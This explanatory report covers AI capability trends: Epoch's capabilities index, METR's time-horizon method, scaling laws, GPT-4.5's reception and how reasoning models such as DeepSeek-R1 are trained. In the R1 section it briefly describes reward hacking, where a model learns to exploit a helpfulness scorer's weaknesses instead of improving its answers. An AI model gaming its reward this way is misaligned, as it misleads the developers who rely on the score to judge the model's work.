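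A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the candidate curves on data it had held back. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against later models. Then it added the next model, refitted the curves and checked again. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a period with many releases can otherwise look like a period of fast progress.

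It made this comparison on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. But several of the upward curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether the pace rose once, in 2024, or has kept rising.

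The choice of candidates somewhat favoured acceleration. Five of the eight could only bend upwards, so few could fit a gradual slowdown. That matters less than it might seem, because the single straight line should have predicted best if progress had been steady.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code for each task and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggested that progress there had not sped up because labs had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. WeirdML scores kept rising steadily, so even this exception to the acceleration is not evidence of a slowdown.

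The exception is relevant to how widely the acceleration applies. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Labs can use these checks to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check.

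### Why Epoch's figures differ

Epoch has published several rates of progress, and they are easy to confuse. They come from different periods and different shapes of curve.

| Analysis | Models covered | Shape | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a break | Dec 2021 – Dec 2025 | Two lines that meet | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Reasoning models compared with others | Mar 2023 – Jun 2026 | Two separate lines | 6 | 14 |
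| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then to o1 | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | Differences between single models | 1.4 | 22 |

The last row converts the gains of 1.5 and 15 points into yearly rates. It exaggerates the contrast because it starts and ends with unusually strong models, with a weak stretch in between.

The earlier rate of 8.3 points is higher than the others because it includes models from 2022. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March that year, about 9 points above the previous record and 7 below GPT-4. The 6-point figure excludes those gains because it covers conventional models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI calculated that figure from data accessed in September 2026.

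The progress people experienced was also less even than a steady 6 points a year. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the fitted line when it came out. A year later, Claude 3 Opus, by then the best available model, was nearly 3 points below it. Some of the apparent stall was therefore the trend catching up with GPT-4.

The separate lines also give an estimate of the jump from reasoning models. On the day o1-preview was released, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for conventional models was at about 132.6, a difference equal to roughly nine months of progress at the conventional rate. The newer data also have narrower intervals, but the interval for GPT-4, 120.8 to 130.1, is still too wide to determine what happened in 2023.

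### How METR measures time horizons

The ECI has no natural unit. METR instead expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the five-step procedure.

1. METR assembles a collection of tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The current version has 228. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.
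2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacked usable measurements and relied on an expert's figure.
3. Each AI model attempts each task several times without help, and the scoring program records success or failure. The time the model takes does not count.
4. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time t. The formula is log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), where p is the probability of success. The model's log-odds of success therefore fall by β each time the task doubles in length.
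5. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. At that point the log-odds are zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has α = 2 and β = 0.5. On a one-minute task, log₂(t) is zero, so the log-odds are 2 and the model has an 88% chance of success. At 16 minutes, four doublings later, the log-odds are zero and the chance is 50%, so the model's horizon is 16 minutes. At 64 minutes, the chance of success is 27%. A user who needed an 80% success rate could rely on this model only for tasks of up to a little over two minutes.

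Models can do some tasks of a given length quite reliably and hardly ever manage others, so a horizon of 16 minutes does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on each 16-minute task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded at every attempt on a given task or failed at every attempt, whereas METR's curve would imply about 60%.

METR's first version of the measure gives the following horizons for models released in 2023 and 2024, which Epoch AI lists alongside its own index:

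| Model | Date | ECI | Time horizon in minutes (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 126.6 | 6.4 (2.9–12.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (updated) | Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 6.6 (3.2–12.2) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 18.7 (9.5–34.4) |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 135.2 | 22.2 (11.6–40.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Oct 2024 | 134.1 | 29.6 (14.0–59.1) |
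| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 39.2 (17.6–84.4) |

The horizon followed much the same pattern as the ECI. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then grew sixfold in about eight months. The intervals for GPT-4 Turbo and o1 do not overlap.

Conventional models accounted for even more of this rise than of the rise in the ECI. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the horizon from 6.6 to 29.6 minutes, and o1 added only another ten. OpenAI's conventional models improved much less, with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o reaching 9.2 minutes.

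### How fast has the horizon been doubling?

METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks to the collection, removed 15 and changed 53. This raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimated doubling time for the recent period became shorter.

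| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and nearly 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days. At the 90-day pace since 2024, it would grow about 17-fold, but METR gives no interval for that estimate, which is based on only a few models.

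On the new tasks, METR's estimates rose for later models and fell for earlier ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and the first GPT-4 Turbo's, from November 2023, fell from 8.5 to 3.6. So in the eight months after GPT-4, OpenAI's horizon grew by more than half on the old tasks but barely grew on the new ones. As with the ECI, the evidence on 2023 changes with small decisions about what to measure. METR acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

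How fast progress looks in 2024 also depends on which model the measurement starts from. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024, compared with 135 in 2025 and about 210 historically. By that estimate, 2024 was only slightly faster than usual. The 185-day figure matches the growth from the first GPT-4 Turbo, at about 8.5 minutes, to o1. Starting instead with the April 2024 version, at 6.6 minutes, gives a doubling time of about 98 days, mainly because the starting date is five months later. Epoch AI also found a speed-up in the METR data, but dated it to October 2024 and estimated it at 40%, well below the 85% in its own index.

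In all these versions, the horizon was growing at least as fast in 2024 as it had since 2019. It is unclear from them whether growth that year was modestly faster than the long-run trend or the start of a much faster one. Later data fit the faster trend better, and reports in November 2026 put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

### Is a half-hour task harder than a two-minute one?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve relating difficulty to the time a task takes humans. They found that the assumption roughly holds over most of the range, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than to go from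 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

The flexible version also predicted results on unseen tasks more accurately than METR's approach did, by all 12 measures tested. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Every model in the table above except o1 has a horizon between 2 and 30 minutes. A fairly small improvement could move a model from one end of the flat stretch to the other, so part of the 2024 rise in horizon length may have been easy to gain.

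But the same paper contains a strong defence of METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match. Because METR assumes a straight line, its minutes are in effect a relabelled ability score. That score draws on each model's results across tasks of every length, so the flat stretch barely distorts it.

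The sixfold rise of 2024 therefore reflects a real gain in ability on METR's tasks. People usually take it to mean that models could handle tasks six times as long, which is doubtful. The method also doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to what models could do.

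Another possible weakness is that METR's calculation treats the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post from late November, included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

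The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too short by that proportion too, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. METR's change of tasks had a bigger effect, cutting the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, in which case the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average engineer would need. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR had not published the necessary data.

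### Why recent progress is harder to measure

METR's tasks distinguished the models of 2024 well, but they have become too easy for those of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra added that METR had guessed the human times for most of these long tasks rather than measuring them. In version 1.1, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

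The most recent evidence makes 2024 look slow only in comparison with what followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice that rate by the time of the assessment, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

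The change is smaller for public models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025. It then rose by about 18 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

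## Did training larger models stop paying off?

Capability rose steeply in late 2024, but the gains came from reasoning models and mid-sized models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they do not show that bigger models were still worth building. The reports that November were about the bigger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each trained or were developing, and each company was disappointed. OpenAI released its model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was about as good as the scaling laws implied but very expensive to run, and OpenAI soon found cheaper ways to improve its models.

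### The formula and what it predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3, or about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the authors. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, provided the lab split the compute sensibly between model size and data:

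L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% cut. A model with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with ten times the compute, to 2.38 with a hundred times and to 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this floor into the formula:

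L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and finite training data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a lab with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on less data.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier group's use of one training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they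 could have been.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. The result meant that larger models would need much more text.

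Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that Hoffmann's group had stopped one of its fits too early. Their corrected formula has E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and it recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Applied to Chinchilla and to larger models with the same balance, it gives these losses:

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
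|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, but the total loss falls by only 2.7%, then 1.8%, then 1.2%. The table therefore supports both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. The rows for larger amounts of compute are extrapolations, because the models used for the fit had at most about 16 billion parameters.

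### Why steady returns can feel like a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord took a pessimistic view in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), concluding that scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord argued that in most fields, needing 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would be a sign that things were going badly. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but they don't change the shape of the curve relating compute to performance.

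The curve also means that the pace of progress depends on how fast budgets grow. In the figures Ord used, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and a hundredfold increase takes 40. If spending grows more slowly, visible progress slows too, even though the scaling law still holds exactly.

Ord's main example is that halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. This makes scaling look somewhat worse than it is. Loss is logarithmic, so that drop raises the probability a model typically assigns to the right token from 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold improvement.

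It is also hard to know how useful a given fall in loss will be. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, while the answer to a hard question may depend on a few difficult ones. Small gains can compound. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task 12% of the time, but raising its accuracy to 95% per step increases that to 36%. But some of the fall in loss comes from things few customers would pay for, such as better recall of obscure facts. Ord accepted that the real-world benefits might scale much better than the loss, and that this could justify the cost.

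### What the November reports said

The Information published the first report, "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows", about a model known internally as Orion. According to the passages that Platformer quoted, Altman had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had tried it said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said Orion was better at language but might not be better at coding.

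A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. The full article is available on NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*.

| Model | Reported problem | Anonymous sources | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | Missed its performance target; weak on unfamiliar coding questions | Two people | Declined to comment |
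| Next Gemini (Google) | Below internal expectations | Three people | "Pleased with the progress we're seeing" |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | Better than the older Opus, but by too little for its size and cost | Two people on the difficulties, one of them on the result | Still planned to release it, but gave no date |

The Reuters report by Hu and Tong relied on three unnamed sources for its account of delays and disappointing results at major labs. Sutskever was the only prominent insider who said on the record that pretraining had plateaued. Some of the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three reports may not be independent.

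The claims about Orion held up well. One of Bloomberg's sources correctly said OpenAI was unlikely to release it before early 2025, and the model did turn out to be weak at coding. The claim about Google is the hardest to assess because it came with no test result or comparison. In the same week, an experimental Gemini model took first place on Chatbot Arena.

Anthropic had removed the promise of a new Opus "later this year" from its website by October. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available models. Anthropic never released a model called Claude 3.5 Opus.

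Bloomberg's sources talked about coding, cost and expectations. They did not say whether any model's loss had matched its forecast, so their accounts do not contradict Anthropic's statement about scaling laws.

### Was Orion too small a step?

OpenAI's employees were comparing Orion with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which nobody could have repeated in 2024. That jump had taken 33 months and roughly 100 times the compute, according to figures Jaime Sevilla gave Time. Orion used only about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Scaling laws relate performance to multiples of compute, so a tenfold increase is about half as big a step as a hundredfold one. The laws therefore predicted a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

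A rough calculation is consistent with Sevilla's estimate that another hundredfold step would take up to a million GPUs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a model a hundredfold larger in compute would take 2 × 10^27. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip at the time, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, finishing in 100 days would take about 580,000 chips. The largest known cluster, Elon Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000.

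This is the best explanation of the disappointment with Orion, particularly because some staff had hoped for a model that could write a PhD thesis. It explains less about Claude 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg's source said that model had improved by less than it should have *given its size*, which is a complaint about the returns from training a larger model. But that is one anonymous person's judgement, and it may have been about benchmark scores rather than loss.

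### Were the labs running out of data?

Hu and Tong wrote that AI models had used up all the world's easily accessible data. Narayanan and colleagues argued that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4-class models, because these were already trained on most of the readily available sources.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024), the most careful estimate of when training text will run out, gives a later date, most likely around 2028. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text (interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). It judges only 10–40% of web text good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can stretch the supply up to fivefold, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so models would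 use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. A model using all of it efficiently would take about 2,500 times GPT-4's compute.

Text that was easy to get would run out sooner. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with GPT-4's compute would train on about 8 trillion tokens, one with ten times the compute on 26 trillion, and one with a hundred times on 82 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10–40% are usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion. So there was probably enough for Orion, but repeating the jump in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have required training on the same text several times or finding other sources.

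The kind of data mattered more than the total amount. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's poor coding partly on a lack of coding data, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Time that high-quality data was particularly scarce for mathematics and reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI set up a team to work on the shortage and tried to fill the gap by training Orion partly on text from its own older models, GPT-4 and o1. One employee worried that Orion would end up resembling them.

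OpenAI researchers later gave the strongest support for the data explanation. In a discussion summarised in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team said that compute no longer limited the best models it could produce. The team estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same things. That is a reason to expect pretraining to get harder, but it does not show that GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling curve.

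### Failed runs and delayed releases

Large training runs can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to scaling laws. Hu and Tong reported that hardware failures and power shortages had disrupted runs, and that researchers may not learn how good a model is until the end of a run, which can take months.

Narayanan and colleagues accepted that labs had trained larger models without releasing them, and suggested three possible reasons:

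- The run had technical difficulties, such as training that failed to settle on a good solution or faults in coordinating several data centres.
- The model was so little better than GPT-4 that releasing it would have been embarrassing.
- The model was little better than GPT-4, and the developer was spending a long time trying to improve it through fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples.

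They did not think outsiders could tell which explanation was right. Later evidence suggests that Orion's delay was mostly due to slow fine-tuning, since Bloomberg reported months of further training after the first stage ended. Technical difficulties also delayed the model but did not prevent it from working. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company had to spread the run over several. For Claude 3.5 Opus, embarrassment is the more likely reason, because Anthropic had a finished model and already sold a cheaper one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that beat the older Opus.

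### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described it as the company's "largest and best model for chat yet".

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's size or training compute. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved 40% of their maximum speed, the run used 6 to 29 times GPT-4's compute, a range that includes Karpathy's figure.

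GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That was two and a half times the price of the original GPT-4, and 15 times GPT-4o's launch price for input and 10 times for output.

OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5 alongside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released a month earlier. The first row shows scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

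| Benchmark | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Multilingual MMLU | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by 18 points on GPQA and 24 on SimpleQA. Its AIME score was about four times as high, even though it had none of the training that makes reasoning models good at mathematics. These gains are inconsistent with a plateau in pretraining. But o3-mini scored well above GPT-4.5 in science, mathematics and programming, the subjects people were watching.

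GPT-4.5's biggest commercial problem was coding. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified four months earlier, 11 points more than GPT-4.5, and was far cheaper. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI saw this as "a big disaster".

OpenAI seemed unsure how to present the model. Fortune (2025) reported that the technical document released with it at first included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI deleted within hours. According to The Verge, the company also conceded in the original text that the model performed below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said at launch that it might not keep offering such a costly model to developers in the long term.

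Users noticed only a slight improvement with GPT-4.5. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. They had preferred GPT-4's answers to those of GPT-3.5 70% of the time. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better" but had trouble pointing to clear examples, and he remembered having the same trouble when he compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

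Some people drew stronger conclusions from GPT-4.5. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called it proof that the scaling paradigm could continue (The Decoder, *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*). Lockwood called it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. Chen had a commercial interest in the model, but he was closer to the truth about the laws. Lockwood mainly argued that the model's quality did not justify its running costs, which can be true even if the laws hold.

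### Was GPT-4.5 below the curve?

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested this by plotting earlier models' benchmark scores against the logarithm of their pretraining compute, fitting a line, and extending it to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored roughly where the line predicted, a little better in some areas and a little worse in others, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025).

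A rough comparison using the Epoch Capabilities Index also shows no collapse in returns from training larger models. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4, 128 to 130 for the versions of GPT-4o and 142.3 for o1. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by three each year, GPT-4.5 had about 86 times GPT-4's effective compute and gained about 6 points for each tenfold increase. The same calculation gives about 7 points for the step to GPT-4 from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The comparison is rough because the interval for InstructGPT's score is about 32 points wide.

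A stronger argument against very large models came seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a smaller model that scored 137.4 on the index, level with GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 may have contributed to this result, since labs can train a smaller model on a larger one's output. Even so, customers had little reason to pay for GPT-4.5 unless they needed its broader knowledge or liked its writing.

### What OpenAI did instead

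GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch attributes this to OpenAI finding a way to improve its models with less compute. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the stages after it. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling the compute for those later stages became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining.

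Epoch gives the example of a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the further training would add $4 million. Epoch estimated that the new methods could match the performance of an ordinary model with about a tenth of the pretraining, though it cautioned that this figure was rough and varied by benchmark. Given these savings, a lab would have cut back on larger pretraining runs even if their returns had not changed.

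Epoch found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they did not produce the best models. The sceptics were therefore right that progress no longer came from making each new flagship model much larger.

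Training larger models still produced gains, at least on the evidence from GPT-4.5. It scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, which does not fit Sutskever's statement that results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued", and fits Marcus's claim that the field was stuck even less well. Talk of "the end of scaling" accurately described what the labs did next, but on this evidence the reason was not that larger models had stopped improving.

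It was also premature, because scaling up the later stages of training would not stay cheap for long. Epoch cites an estimate that labs could scale up these stages tenfold every four months. At that rate, the later stages would cost as much as pretraining within about a year, and tripling them would no longer be cheap. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of good pretraining data or of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning could prove it wrong.

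## What are reasoning models, and how general were their gains?

The later training that was such good value for labs in 2024 was mostly reinforcement learning, the method that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Both kinds of model can write out their working, but an ordinary model learned to do so by imitating people's writing. To make a reasoning model, a lab has the model attempt each problem many times and trains it to produce more of the working that led to right answers. The lab therefore needs a way to tell which answers are right, which is easy in mathematics but hard in a subject like biography. The method brought huge gains on tasks with checkable answers, and people still disagree about how much it improved anything else.

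### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI kept the recipe for o1 to itself. DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, used the simplest version:

1. DeepSeek took the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model copies worked examples.
2. It gave the model a problem in mathematics, programming or logic, with an instruction to write the working first and the answer afterwards, each between its own markers.
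3. The model made 16 separate attempts at the problem.
4. A program scored each attempt. It compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against a set of tests, and also rewarded the model for using the markers. It did not judge the working.
5. DeepSeek adjusted the model so that the better attempts became more likely and the worse ones less likely, then moved on to new problems.

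The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on pretraining, because it can't reinforce right answers that the model never produces.

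R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the AIME, the American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The model increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often.

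R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and its working was hard to read. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples and later added a second round of fine-tuning. The second round used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A last stage of reinforcement learning covered ordinary requests as well as checkable problems.

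No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so for ordinary requests DeepSeek trained a second model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers. It used this scorer only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 rounds, because with more rounds R1 could learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses instead of writing better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. As early as January 2025, then, the method could be used on tasks that no program can check, but only for a limited number of rounds.

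### Spending more on each answer

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included charts showing that accuracy on the AIME rose with more reinforcement learning and with more compute per question once the model was trained. Using more compute per question mostly means writing more tokens of reasoning. This second result was more novel commercially, because customers could now buy a better answer from the same model.

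Both charts used a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. The scaling laws for pretraining show the same diminishing returns. Narayanan and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis. Outside researchers who tried to reconstruct the second chart concluded that it probably stopped at around 2,000 tokens, and that o1 did not write more when asked to. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether accuracy was about to level off.

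Another way to use more compute is to have the model attempt the same question many times. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%. Having a trained scoring system choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, which is about three more correct answers on a 15-question exam than with a single attempt.

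### When more attempts stop helping

Letting a model try repeatedly looked especially promising where a program could test each attempt. In principle, a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one by trying until an answer passed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this fails if the test sometimes accepts wrong answers.

If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, and a test passes every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 7% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. If the model retries until an answer passes, that answer has a 30/37 (about 81%) chance of being right, however many attempts it takes.

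| Attempts allowed | Chance of a right answer, perfect test | Chance of a right answer, faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81% |

A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always beat this one, whatever the weaker model's budget.

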